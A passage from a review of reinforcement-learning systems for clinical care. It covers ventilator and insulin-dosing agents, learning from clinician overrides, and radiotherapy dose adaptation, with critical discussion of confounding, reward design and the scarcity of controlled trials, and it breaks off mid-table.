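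Lee and colleagues developed VentPilot using data from 3,002 adults and tested it on data from 283 in Seoul and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic in the United States. After weighting to adjust for recorded differences between patients, closer agreement with VentPilot's advice was associated with 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic.

Ventilator-free days are usually the number of days in the first 28 that a patient is alive and off the ventilator, with patients who die counted as zero. If survivors average 20 such days and their time on the ventilator doesn't change, mortality would have to fall by 25 percentage points to produce a five-day difference. Better settings alone are unlikely to have so large an effect, so differences between the patients probably explain at least part of the gap.

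The same confounding affects comparisons based on whether doses matched the AI Clinician's advice. A doctor may depart from VentPilot's advice because of a new complication seen at the bedside but never entered in the database, and weighting can balance only recorded factors.

Statisticians can estimate how strong such a hidden factor would have to be. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, explains the E-value with a study in which an RL model chose when to start vasopressin, a vasopressor, in septic shock. The study covered more than 14,000 patients and projected an odds ratio for death of 0.81 if doctors had followed the model. For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, this corresponds to a risk ratio of about √0.81 = 0.9, or 1.11 when inverted. The E-value is then

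1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) ≈ 1.46

A hidden factor associated with both the treatment and death, each with a risk ratio of 1.46, could therefore explain the whole projected benefit. A factor that strong is quite plausible in intensive care.

Lee and colleagues also ran fitted Q-evaluation, which favoured VentPilot over the doctors. But this estimate came from recorded care too, and it uses the study's own reward units. Only a trial that assigns patients to care with or without the advice can show whether the advice helps. *REALVENT* is a planned trial of this kind for a different system. Its protocol, *Real-time algorithm-driven ventilation feedback to improve lung-protective ventilation in patients with ARDS*, describes randomly assigning patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The outcomes include ventilator-free days, deaths and staff workload.

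### IntelliLung: a reward designed with clinicians

Clinicians can also state their preferences in advance. Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, describe a European project with 15 medical and technical partners in which clinicians helped choose the patient data, the actions and the reward. They wanted patients off the ventilator sooner, with vital measurements in safe ranges in the meantime. At each step the agent earns points for every measurement within its range:

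| Measurement | Range | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pH | 7.3 to 7.45 | 2 |
| Oxygen pressure in arterial blood | 55 to 80 mmHg | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation in arterial blood | 88 to 96% | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation from a skin sensor | 88 to 96% | 2 |
| Carbon dioxide pressure in arterial blood | 28 to 55 mmHg | 2 |
| Mean arterial pressure | 60 to 109 mmHg | 1 |
| Heart rate | 70 to 109 a minute | 1 |

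The program divides the points by 12, the maximum, and subtracts 1. If a patient has a heart rate of 65 and both saturation readings are 98%, the agent receives 7 ÷ 12 − 1, or about −0.42. Without the subtraction, the agent could get more reward by keeping a stable patient on the ventilator for longer. The last part of the reward is proportional to the patient's ventilator-free days.

These numbers contain judgements that other clinicians might dispute. Half of the points concern oxygen, and a saturation of 98% earns none, because Yousuf and colleagues wanted to avoid too much oxygen as well as too little. They also changed the usual definition of ventilator-free days to distinguish patients who died on the ventilator from those who died after leaving it. On a 30-day scale, a patient who leaves the ventilator on day 10 and dies on day 20 gets 10 ventilator-free days instead of zero, the same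 as a survivor who needed the ventilator for 20 days. Many patients would probably not regard these two outcomes as equal. Because the rule is written down, anyone can see it and object, which is much harder with a preference hidden in a neural network.

Clinicians also divided each of the six ventilator settings into ranges, which gave 26,880 possible combinations. The team limited the agent to the 1,870 that doctors had actually used, reasoning that doctors avoid dangerous combinations. This rules out combinations whose effects nobody has observed. But if a doctor used a combination for one patient, the agent can choose it for any other, including patients it might harm.

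Theilen, Huhle and colleagues are now testing the system in shadow mode in a prospective study, described in *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)* (2026). They plan to include 530 adults expected to need a ventilator for more than 24 hours. The team trained the software on 10,057 past stays. The main outcome is the share of time that clinicians' settings fall within the recommended ranges.

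Like the AI Clinician's shadow study, this one cannot show whether patients would benefit. A system that always agreed with clinicians would change nothing, and low agreement could mean that either side is wrong. The team will also measure the time between the software proposing a change and staff making it, a secondary outcome that may be more informative. If staff regularly lower the oxygen at 8 am after the software suggested it at 2 am, earlier advice might have spared patients some hours of excess oxygen, which a later trial could test.

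### What an override can reveal

Clinicians never see the disagreements that shadow mode produces, but when they are shown recommendations, they override many of them. A review of medication alerts found override rates between 46% and 96%. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should train on overrides, because each one records an expert's comparison of the system's recommendation with another action. They developed the idea while working on a system for chronic disease, where the same clinicians see the same patients for months and can observe the results.

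Learning from these decisions is difficult because clinicians accept or override recommendations for very different reasons. In the paper's example, a system recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that reduces hospital stays for heart failure by about 26%, to a 67-year-old patient. An experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and potassium and accepts. A nurse practitioner two years out of training knows that guidelines recommend the drug but has never started it alone, so she refers the patient to a cardiologist. Another clinician early in her career accepts because she accepts 95% of all recommendations. A program that only counted responses would record two for the drug and one against, although only the first clinician had really assessed it.

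Singh and colleagues distinguish five reasons for an override, each of which calls for a different response:

| Reason | Example | What developers should change |
|---|---|---|
| Extra knowledge | The patient has told the doctor that they don't take their tablets | The patient data that the system uses |
| Medical judgement | The doctor thinks the patient's potassium is too high for the drug | The reward |
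| Practical obstacles | There is no time to explain the drug at this visit | Nothing |
| Local rules | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The description of the clinic |
| Unfamiliarity | The clinician has never started the drug | The estimate of the clinician's capability, and the support offered |

Payment can also influence the choice. If a clinic earns a fee for each visit, a referral brings in money and passes responsibility to someone else. If it earns money when the patient reaches a health target, a delay costs it money. Clinicians rarely think about this for each patient, but over the years a clinic trains its staff and builds its routines around what it is paid for. The framework therefore makes the reward depend on the payment contract as well as on the patient and the action. Singh and colleagues favour contracts that pay for results. But these could also introduce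 a bias, because a clinic paid for every patient below a blood pressure threshold gains most easily from patients who are already just above it.

To allow for unfamiliarity, the framework gives each clinician a capability score, κ, between 0 and 1 for each area of medicine, and adds it to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(clinician prefers own action) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (reward of own action − reward of recommendation)))

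β = β₀ + β₁κ

With a reward gap of 1.1, a β of 1 means that the clinician picks the better action 75% of the time. With a β of 0.2, this falls to about 55%, so the choice reveals little. When the program learns the reward, it also weights each interaction by β.

The purpose is to prevent what the paper calls suppression bias, in which a system stops recommending a good treatment because many clinicians don't feel able to carry it out. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians have a capability of 0.2 and override the heart drug, while the other 15 have a capability of 1 and accept it. The result depends on the two constants:

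| Constants | Weight of each override | Weight of each acceptance | Total against the drug | Total for the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1 | 1 | 35 | 15 |
| β₀ = 0.5, β₁ = 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 21 | 15 |
| β₀ = 0.2, β₁ = 0.8 | 0.36 | 1 | 12.6 | 15 |

With these capabilities, the drug ranks higher only if β₁ is more than 2.5 times β₀. The adjustment reduces suppression bias but prevents it only if developers choose the constants well, which requires knowing how capable the clinicians are.

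Estimating capability is harder still. The program starts with credentials and years of experience. It then rates clinicians as more capable when the current reward model predicts their decisions well, updates the reward model with the new ratings, and repeats. If the first reward model wrongly favours referral, clinicians who refer too often will look capable and gain influence over the next version. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and propose to check the finished model against patients' outcomes, starting again if its preferred actions are associated with worse ones. But that comparison can be confounded in the same way as VentPilot's ventilator-free days, and they accept that it requires careful causal analysis.

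The override framework is still a proposal, and its developers plan to report tests on real data separately. The companion paper, *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control*, tried the capability weights on simulated patients. Half of them had clinicians who were slow to increase treatment, and the rest had more active ones. The simulated clinicians treated patients without any recommendations to override, and the program estimated their capability from the results. These were the shares of patients with type 2 diabetes who reached control:

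| Source of treatment | Reward | Patients who reached control |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated clinicians | None | 27% |
| Agent, all clinicians weighted equally | For each milestone | 16% |
| Agent, capable clinicians weighted more | For each milestone | 17% |
| Agent, capable clinicians weighted more | For the final result only | 42% |

The paper's figures don't support its claim that the capability weights caused the improvement. With the same reward, the weights raised the result from 16% to 17%, and for high blood pressure the share fell from 14% to 12%. The large gain appeared only when the reward changed as well. The study did not try the final-result reward with equal weights, so it can't show how much the capability weights contributed.

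### Whose preference the agent learns

Even fully capable clinicians would not all want the same thing. Suppose half of the doctors in a unit choose small ventilator changes 90% of the time and the other half choose large ones 90% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all of their choices would assign both options the same reward, because each wins 50% of the comparisons. The result would be the same for a unit in which every doctor was indifferent between the two.

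VDSS avoids the problem by keeping a separate profile for each clinician, but a patient's treatment may then change with the shift. If the day doctor prefers decisive adjustments and the night doctor prefers cautious ones, the system's advice will change every 12 hours even if the patient's condition does not. Li and colleagues mention shift handovers as one reason ventilator care is inconsistent, and personalising advice to clinicians could add to that inconsistency.

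Giving experts more weight does not settle disagreements either. Experts often have similar training and habits, and Singh and colleagues warn that their method would amplify any error the experts share. If experienced doctors tend to withhold a treatment from patients of a particular ethnic group without a medical reason, the method would treat this as reliable evidence. It has no safeguard against this yet, and Singh and colleagues consider one necessary before wide use.

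Patients may disagree with all of their doctors. In the discharge-summary study, the researchers instructed the language model that a move to hospice care or a decision against further life support strongly favoured a score of 3. A patient near the end of life who wanted to stop aggressive treatment, and did so comfortably, would therefore rank below almost any patient who recovered. This ranking is defensible for comparing medical results, but as a reward for treatment it ignores that the patient got what they wanted.

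Templin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, review several ways to include patients' wishes. Some RL methods use questionnaires to estimate how much a patient values quality of life compared with survival, then look for a treatment that suits those values. Others represent doctor and patient as two software agents that exchange offers until they agree. Tang and colleagues' set-valued policies leave the choice to doctor and patient, but only among treatments that are almost equally good by the agent's own reward. A patient who would accept a clearly lower chance of survival to avoid a ventilator might not find that option in the set.

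PiPrO learns how much weight to give the community's view relative to physicians' view. It computes a score from a text representing each view, then takes a weighted average of the two scores. If the community's score is 0.8 with a weight of 25%, and the physicians' score is 0.4 with the remaining 75%, the result is 0.5. In simulations, the learned weight moved towards physicians when the community's feedback became noisier, and towards the community when physicians' feedback became more biased.

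This makes the balance visible, so a hospital could debate whether 25% is right. However, Templin and colleagues tested the method only on simulated opinions, not on treatment decisions over time. Using a single weight for everyone also means treating disagreement mainly as a data-quality problem. When a doctor wants to prolong life and a patient wants to go home, both may be clear about their reasons, and averaging their preferences may suit neither.

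### When acceptance reinforces habit

A system that learns from accepted recommendations also influences which recommendations clinicians can accept. Suppose it proposes 60 small ventilator changes and 40 large ones to a clinician who accepts 95% of each. She accepts 57 small changes and 38 large ones. If the system only counts acceptances, it will infer that she prefers small changes and propose them more often, which leads her to accept even more of them. Dividing by the number of proposals shows that she accepted both at the same rate. But once the system stops proposing large changes, it gets no new data on them, and this correction no longer helps.

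Singh and colleagues describe how this could harm patients, using the example of a clinic that has trained its staff to refer few patients to cardiologists. Staff override the system's referral advice, so the system gives it less often. Some patients who need a cardiologist then get worse, but their records look like ordinary deterioration because nobody recommended or refused a referral. Meanwhile overrides become rarer, so a hospital that judged the software by its acceptance rate would think it was improving.

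The paper suggests occasionally showing recommendations that the system has come to rate poorly, comparing its advice with guidelines, and tracking what it has stopped recommending. The first is a form of exploration. The risk is small for a referral to a cardiologist, since the clinician can decline, but for a ventilated patient, developers would have to limit exploration to settings that have already passed the safety checks. It would also take up clinicians' time with advice they are likely to reject, and in the simulated ward they already stopped 29% of safe recommendations.

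## Insulin dosing and the few trials on patients

RL-DITR, an agent that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, has results from a trial in which its advice affected patients' treatment, unlike any of the sepsis and ventilator agents described so far. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) built the agent and tested it on 16 patients in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*.

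People with type 2 diabetes respond poorly to insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and some need to inject it. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages blood vessels and nerves over years, while too much can lower glucose enough within hours to make the patient lose consciousness. Doctors therefore adjust the dose gradually based on regular glucose readings, usually aiming for 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L.

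### A simulated patient to practise on

Wang and colleagues used the records of 12,981 patients from two hospitals in Shanghai, covering 119,941 days of treatment. They divided each day into seven steps, one before and one after each meal and one at bedtime. Staff normally measure glucose and decide on insulin at these times, so this division probably distorts the order of events less than the fixed four-hour blocks used for sepsis.

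The researchers first trained a patient model, a neural network that takes a patient's history and a proposed dose and predicts the next glucose reading. The model then uses each prediction as the starting point for the next one. The agent can therefore try doses that no doctor gave that patient and get the model's glucose predictions for the next day.

The agent receives a reward after every reading, which depends only on glucose. The formula gives these values:

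| Glucose (mmol/L) | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below 3.9 | −1 |
| 4.0 | 0.1 |
| 6.2 | 1 |
| 8.6 | 0.5 |
| 10.0 | 0 |
| 11.1 | −0.5 |
| Above about 12.1 | −1 |

The sudden drop in reward at 3.9 discourages the agent from aiming too low. But a reading of 2.5, which is an emergency, is penalized no more than a reading of 12.5, which is a minor problem. The discount factor is 0.9 per step, so a reading one day (seven steps) after the next one counts about half as much (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

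The agent is trained towards three goals: choosing recorded doses that led to high rewards, choosing doses that led to high rewards in the patient model, and staying close to the dose the doctor actually gave. If the doctor gave 12 units but 16 units scores better in the patient model, the agent will tend to choose a dose in between. Learning from the doctors' demonstrations in this way limits the damage when the patient model is wrong, but it also limits how far the agent can improve on the doctors.

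The patient model's predictions missed the real glucose reading by an average of 2.1 mmol/L in test patients from the training hospitals and 2.3 mmol/L in patients from elsewhere. When it predicts an excellent 6.0, the real reading could easily be 3.9, on the edge of the range where the reward drops to −1. The supervision from doctors' doses is therefore an important part of the design.

### Comparison with 15 doctors

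Wang and colleagues next compared the agent's doses with those of 15 doctors for 40 past patients. Three diabetes specialists, who did not know where each plan came from, agreed on a reference dose for each of 226 injections. The average differences from that reference were:

| Who chose the dose | Average difference (units) |
|---|---|
| Doctors with 8 to 20 years' experience | 0.95 |
| RL-DITR | 1.18 |
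| Doctors with 4 to 7 years' experience | 1.27 |
| Doctors with 1 to 3 years' experience | 1.46 |

The standard rule for adjusting insulin changes the dose in steps of two units, so all four groups' doses were close to the specialists'. In a second comparison, on cases from a hospital that supplied no training data, specialists preferred the agent's plan to the treating doctor's about 65% of the time.

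No patient received the agent's doses, so both tests measure only agreement with experts. The specialists also came from one of the two hospitals whose records were used to train the agent. The agent may have learned that hospital's dosing habits, which would give it an advantage over doctors trained elsewhere.

The team then connected the software to the hospital's live records, and three endocrinologists reviewed 40 of its plans at the bedside. When they repeated the review at least two weeks later, they adopted 77.5% of the plans, more than the first time. Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to growing trust. They describe no retraining between the reviews, so the increase probably came from a change in the doctors rather than the agent.

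### Sixteen patients without a control group

The trial took place on a diabetes ward in Shanghai between June and October 2022. The 16 patients received doses based on the agent's advice for up to five days, with standard meals, no planned exercise and no changes to their other diabetes drugs. The software read each patient's data in real time, but a doctor confirmed the insulin doses twice a day and could reject any recommendation. Doctors adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. This was decision oversight, since the paper does not mention using the rejections to retrain the agent.

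Average glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 in the last 24. The share of time within the target range, measured by a sensor worn on the skin, rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. Time below 3.9 mmol/L barely changed, from 1.2% to 1.3%, or about 19 minutes a day. No patient had severe low glucose, defined as a reading below 2.2 mmol/L or an episode that required another person's help.

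A trial without a control group can show that the software works on a ward, that doctors are willing to use it and that it causes no frequent, obvious harm, but not that the agent caused the improvement. These patients were admitted because their glucose was too high, and they would have received insulin and regular meals anyway. When Wang and colleagues calculated how many patients they needed, they assumed that doctors adjusting insulin by themselves would lower glucose from 11 mmol/L by 2.5, which is exactly the reduction that the agent and the doctors achieved together.

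Sixteen patients are also too few to establish safety. If 15% of patients treated this way had severe hypoglycemia, a trial of this size would still have a 7% chance of recording no cases.

Doctors at the same hospital had already seen a larger fall in glucose with a system that does not use RL. In *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) used supervised learning, which trains a program on past records to predict the dose. In 23 patients treated for seven days, glucose fell from 11.3 to 7.9 mmol/L, again without a control group. The longer treatment may explain the difference, but the comparison is not evidence that RL caused the fall in the other trial.

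### The controlled trials tested other methods

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a later randomised trial of Chen and colleagues' system, iNCDSS. The researchers randomly assigned 149 patients at three Chinese hospitals to doses recommended by the software or doses chosen by senior diabetes doctors. Over five days, patients in the software group spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 73.6% in the doctors' group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.7 percentage points worse with the software to 8.0 points better. The researchers had decided in advance that a loss of up to 6 points, or 86 minutes a day, would be acceptable, so the software met the criterion for noninferiority. Time spent with low glucose was similar in both groups, and no patient had a severe low.

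Doctors reviewed the software's doses on their morning rounds and adopted 752 of 760. The trial therefore came close to comparing the software alone with senior doctors. But a 1% rejection rate doesn't show how carefully the doctors checked. They may have rejected so few because the doses were good, or because they trusted the system or were busy.

Ying and colleagues refer to Chen and colleagues' paper for the system they tested in this trial, and the best model in that paper was supervised. The trial is not the follow-up to RL-DITR, though the two teams overlap and both systems ran at the same hospital.

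In *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) searched for randomised trials of these systems up to July 2026 and found seven. They describe none of the seven systems as using RL. Two used neural networks that imitate an established insulin-pump controller, and two adapted doses by looking up similar past meals. ABC4D, one of the two that looked up past meals, did no better than an ordinary dose calculator. Users accepted 79% of its recommendations, compared with 94% of the calculator's.

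The clearest benefit came from one of the simplest systems, a voice assistant that asked people at home for their morning glucose and adjusted their insulin using clinician-approved rules. Its users reached a suitable dose in a median of 15 days, while most people in ordinary care had not reached one after 56 days. The assistant adjusted the dose an average of 7.3 times, compared with 1.6 times in ordinary care. Much of the benefit of insulin software may therefore come from adjusting the dose often enough, which does not require a learned policy.

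| System | How it chooses the dose | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-DITR | RL with supervision from doctors' doses | 16 inpatients, no control group | Glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L |
| iNCDSS, first study | Supervised learning | 23 inpatients, no control group | Glucose fell from 11.3 to 7.9 mmol/L |
| iNCDSS, second study | Supervised learning | 149 inpatients, randomised against senior doctors | 76.4% of time in range, compared with 73.6% |
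| Voice assistant | Fixed rules | Outpatients, randomised against ordinary care | 81% reached their glucose goal, compared with 25% |

Two other trials fit the pattern. *A Randomized Clinical Trial for Meal Bolus Decision Using Learning-based Control* (2024) found that doctors who used a program called AP-A to set mealtime insulin controlled glucose no worse than doctors without it. "Learning-based control" covers many methods besides RL. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses* reports a 12-week trial in 84 adults with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin. The system used statistical inference to update its recommendations each week. It lowered HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over about three months, by 0.4 percentage points more than a non-adaptive calculator did.

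A randomised trial of RL-DITR against doctors, or against iNCDSS, would be needed to show whether RL adds anything.

### How few RL systems have reached patients

Only three of the 50 studies (6%) in Frost and colleagues' review included a prospective trial on people. Such evidence is even scarcer in intensive care. *Does Reinforcement Learning Improve Outcomes for Critically Ill Patients?* (2023) reviewed 36 papers published up to March 2022. All of them reported that the agent outperformed clinicians, but they based this on past records, and none showed that patients did better. The review rated the risk of bias as high in every study it assessed, mainly because of how researchers had evaluated the agents.

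Later reviews do not suggest that much has changed. In *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026) looked for randomised trials of any decision software and noted that most research still focuses on building models. New insulin-dosing agents also keep appearing at the development stage. In *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, for example, Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026) designed one that learns from glucose-sensor data.

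Summaries of this literature can make trials on patients seem more common than they are. In *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare*, a review of 46 studies from 2014 to 2024, Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) write that one agent's steroid dosing significantly reduced deaths from sepsis. But the study analysed 23,106 past admissions, so the reduction is only an off-policy estimate.

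Where RL has guided the care of real patients, it has mostly chosen forms of support that carry little physical risk:

- **Opioid misuse.** In the PowerED program, which Frommeyer and colleagues describe, an agent decided how to divide counsellors' time among patients according to their changing needs. Opioid misuse scores improved.
- **Taking diabetes tablets.** Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Reinforcement Learning in Diabetes Mellitus Trial* was a pilot study, now complete, in which an agent learned from each person's responses which text messages helped them take their medicine.
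- **Health prompts.** The phone-based programs that Gazi and colleagues survey also learned online from their users.

These agents could explore and learn from the results because so little was at risk. RL-DITR chose doses of insulin, which can kill, so its developers fixed the policy before the trial and had a doctor confirm every dose. The AI Clinician's planned bedside study takes the same precaution.

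### Why insulin is easier to test than sepsis drugs or radiation

Insulin trials provide far more data per patient than sepsis trials that measure survival. Staff in RL-DITR's trial measured glucose seven times a day, so 16 patients treated for five days could provide 560 readings. Sixteen patients with sepsis would provide 16 survival outcomes, and three or four would be deaths at the mortality rate in the AI Clinician's data. A sepsis trial would need about 4,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 22.5% to 20%. Ying and colleagues could test their question about glucose with 149 patients in total.

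Frequent readings also make learning easier. If glucose is high before lunch, the agent can connect it with the morning's insulin and breakfast. The AI Clinician, by contrast, learned only from whether patients were alive after 90 days. In radiotherapy the delay can be even longer, because a tumour may return or damage to healthy tissue may appear months or years after the last treatment session.

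Glucose is also a better short-term target than blood pressure, because some treatments have improved blood pressure but worsened survival. Wang and colleagues cite long-running studies that link good glucose control to fewer complications of diabetes. A five-day insulin trial can't show that patients live longer or keep their eyesight, but its main measurement, glucose, has a well-established link to both.

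Staff can also correct most insulin dosing mistakes. If a dose is too small, they can raise the next one, and a few more hours of high glucose usually do little harm. If it is too large, they can give sugar, as long as somebody notices in time. Excess fluid in the lungs of a patient with sepsis is harder to reverse, and a dose of radiation cannot be undone.

Insulin dosing also leaves time for a doctor to be involved. Ying and colleagues' software issued doses for the next 24 hours, and doctors checked them during a routine round. By contrast, doctors may have only minutes to change a vasopressor dose for a patient in shock or to review a plan in online adaptive radiotherapy.

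These advantages are greatest in the kind of patient the trials enrolled. The RL-DITR trial and Ying and colleagues' trial both excluded people with acute complications of diabetes and those due to have surgery, and both took place on specialist wards with standard meals. Infection, steroids and tube feeding can quickly change how much insulin a patient needs. Before using either system on general wards or in intensive care, a hospital would need a new trial there, with more frequent checks for low glucose.

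## Changing the radiation dose midway through treatment

In response-adaptive radiotherapy, doctors re-examine the patient partway through the course and change the dose in the remaining fractions according to how the tumour and healthy tissue have responded. This approach is still used mostly in clinical trials, and it gives doctors much more time to decide than online adaptive radiotherapy does.

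Niraula, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A clinical decision support system for AI-assisted decision-making*, describe ARCliDS, an RL system that recommends the new dose. They built one version for lung cancer and one for liver cancer from the records of patients in trials of adaptive treatment:

| | Lung cancer | Liver cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment before the decision | 20 daily fractions | 3 large fractions, then a month's break |
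| Treatment after the decision | 10 fractions | 2 fractions |
| Standard dose per fraction | 2 Gy | 10 Gy |
| Doses the agent can recommend | 1.5 to 4 Gy | 1 to 15 Gy |
| Complication it tries to avoid | Inflammation of the lung | Worsening liver function |
| Patients with full data | 67 | 71 |

The size of each fraction matters as well as the total, because healthy tissue usually suffers more from large fractions than a tumour does. Sun, Niraula and colleagues (2022), in *Precision Radiotherapy via Information Integration of Expert Human Knowledge and AI Recommendation*, converted doses to their equivalent in 2 Gy fractions:

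equivalent dose = total dose × (dose per fraction + α/β) ÷ (2 + α/β)

The constant α/β is lower for tissue that is more sensitive to large fractions. Sun and colleagues used 10 for the tumour and 4 for the lung. Ten fractions of 2 Gy are equivalent to 20 Gy for both. Ten fractions of 4 Gy are equivalent to 46.7 Gy for the tumour and 53.3 Gy for any lung tissue that receives the full dose. Doubling the dose per fraction therefore multiplies the effect on the tumour by 2.3 and on that lung tissue by 2.7. ARCliDS uses a related formula that also covers the very large fractions given to the liver.

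### A patient as a graph of 13 measurements

ARCliDS describes each patient by 13 measurements, which a statistical search selected from 297 candidates for lung cancer and 110 for liver cancer. The lung version uses immune proteins in the blood, features of the tumour on PET scans (which show how actively tissue consumes sugar), genetic markers, and the doses that the tumour and lungs have absorbed. The liver version includes age, cirrhosis, tumour volume and the blood protein albumin.

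Each measurement is a node in a graph, and lines connect the measurements that the statistical search found to be related. A graph neural network passes information only along these lines, so it has fewer connections to learn than an ordinary neural network, which connects every input to every unit in its next layer. Having fewer connections to learn helps when there are only 67 patients.

From this graph the program estimates two probabilities for each possible dose. Tumour control probability (TCP) is the chance that treatment stops the tumour from growing or returning at the treated site. Normal-tissue complication probability (NTCP) is the chance that the radiation causes the complication in the table. Both should rise with the dose, but Niraula and colleagues found that a single graph network sometimes predicted otherwise. They therefore used two networks to estimate the constants μ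 and T in a formula that always rises:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(g − μ) ÷ T))

Here g is the dose the tissue absorbs, μ is the dose at which the probability reaches 50%, and a larger T makes the probability rise more gradually. If μ is 60 Gy, the probability at 70 Gy is 73% when T is 10 and 56% when T is 40.

The formula guarantees the direction of the effect, but the program still has to learn its size from the records, which are misleading in places. Most liver patients with bad outcomes had received lower doses than the others, and those whose livers absorbed the most radiation had no liver complications. Doctors had probably given less radiation to patients with weak livers, so severity of illness confounds these records, as it does in sepsis.

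In pairs of lung patients where treatment had controlled only one patient's tumour, the model gave that patient the higher tumour control probability (TCP) about 73% of the time. The equivalent figure for lung inflammation was 79%. For liver patients, the figures were 74% for tumour control and 68% for side effects, but the tumour control figure varied widely between splits of the data because treatment had controlled almost every tumour. All four figures measure how well the model ranks patients by risk, not whether it correctly predicts the effect of another 1 Gy on an individual patient.

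### How the agent chooses a dose

The basic reward is TCP × (1 − NTCP). It is 1 if tumour control is certain and a complication is impossible, and 0 if a complication is certain. The agent gets a bonus of 1 point if TCP is above 50% and NTCP is below 50%. For lung cancer, the bonus rises to 2 points if TCP is above 70% and NTCP is below 17.2%, which were the goals of the original trial. For liver cancer, it rises to 2 points if TCP is above 90% and NTCP is below 25%.

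For an invented lung patient, the calculation might look like this:

| Dose per fraction | TCP | NTCP | TCP × (1 − NTCP) | Bonus | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 Gy | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.540 | 1 | 1.540 |
| 2.7 Gy | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.593 | 1 | 1.593 |
| 2.8 Gy | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.589 | 2 | 2.589 |
| 3.4 Gy | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.569 | 1 | 1.569 |

The agent recommends 2.8 Gy, although 2.7 Gy has a slightly higher basic score, because 2.8 Gy just meets both of the stricter goals and so earns an extra point. That point is worth as much as the whole range of the basic score, so a small error in an estimate near one of the limits can change the recommendation.

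The basic score also contains a value judgement. A dose with a TCP of 0.90 and an NTCP of 0.40 would score 0.540, the same as the 2.0 Gy option. Some patients would accept a much higher risk of lung inflammation to raise their chance of controlling the cancer by 30 percentage points.

To train the agent, the team used a second program to generate 10,000 synthetic patients with realistic combinations of measurements. The agent learned from the rewards that the model predicted for each patient at every dose. The synthetic patients provided more training examples but no new evidence about radiation, since their outcomes came from a model fitted to 67 or 71 real people. The agent makes only one decision per course of treatment, so it has no later choices to plan for, and the Q-value of a dose is its expected reward.

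Niraula and colleagues then compared the recommendations with the real patients' doses and outcomes. In lung cancer, the agent came close to the doctor's dose in 36% of cases with a good outcome and "improved" 74% of the doses that had led to a bad one. In liver cancer, the figures were 50% and 30%. Any higher dose counted as an improvement if the tumour had returned without complications, and any lower dose counted if there had been a complication. For a patient whose tumour returned after 2.5 Gy fractions, 2.6 Gy and 4 Gy would both count, even if 4 Gy would have badly damaged the lungs. An agent that went higher or lower at random would improve about 50% of doses by this measure, so the 30% for liver cancer is poor.

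### Thirteen doctors decide alone, then with advice

*Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues, 2025) tested how the advice affects doctors. Thirteen radiation oncologists and residents from Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida and the University of Michigan took part. Nine evaluated the same eight past lung patients, and eight evaluated the same nine past liver patients, which gave 72 pairs of decisions for each disease. Four of the participants evaluated both groups.

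For each patient, the doctor first saw the scans, the treatment plan and the clinical details, chose a dose for the remaining fractions and rated their confidence. The next page showed the agent's recommended dose, a chart of TCP and NTCP across the range of doses, the uncertainty of these estimates, and how the patient's measurements compared with other patients'. The doctor then chose a dose again. The second page did not show the doctor's first dose, so a few small changes may have occurred only because doctors misremembered it.

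Doctors changed 41 of the 72 lung decisions (57%) and 34 of the 72 liver decisions (47%). Two doctors changed none of their lung decisions, and at least one changed all eight. But when the team tested each doctor and each patient for an average difference between the first and second doses, most results were not significant.

Both findings can be true because increases and decreases cancel out in the average. A doctor who raises the dose by 0.4 Gy for two patients, lowers it by 0.4 Gy for two others and leaves it unchanged for four has changed half of the decisions, but the average change is zero.

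The tests also had too few changed doses to detect much. Each test randomly swaps the first and second doses and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the real one. If a doctor raised four doses and left four alone, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible arrangements. Two of these, all up and all down, are as extreme as the real result, so the p-value cannot be lower than 2 ÷ 16, or 0.125. A doctor had to change at least six doses for the result to reach the usual threshold of 0.05, but doctors changed between four and five on average. A nonsignificant result is therefore little evidence that the advice had no influence.

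Doctors also tended to make bigger changes when their first dose was further from the agent's, with a correlation of 0.53 for lung and 0.60 for liver. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because both distances are measured from the doctor's first dose. If the first dose, the second dose and the agent's dose were three unrelated numbers with the same spread, the correlation would still be about 0.5. But about a third of the changes would then be away from the agent's dose, and in the study very few were, so the advice did change some doctors' doses, though not always in the same direction.

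### Agreement, trust and the doctor who would not raise a lung dose

Doctors agreed more with one another after seeing the advice. Niraula and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is roughly the share of the variation in doses that comes from differences between patients. The coefficient is 1 if doctors all agree on each patient's dose but doses differ between patients, and close to 0 if the dose depends almost entirely on the doctor.

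| | Alone | With advice |
|---|---|---|
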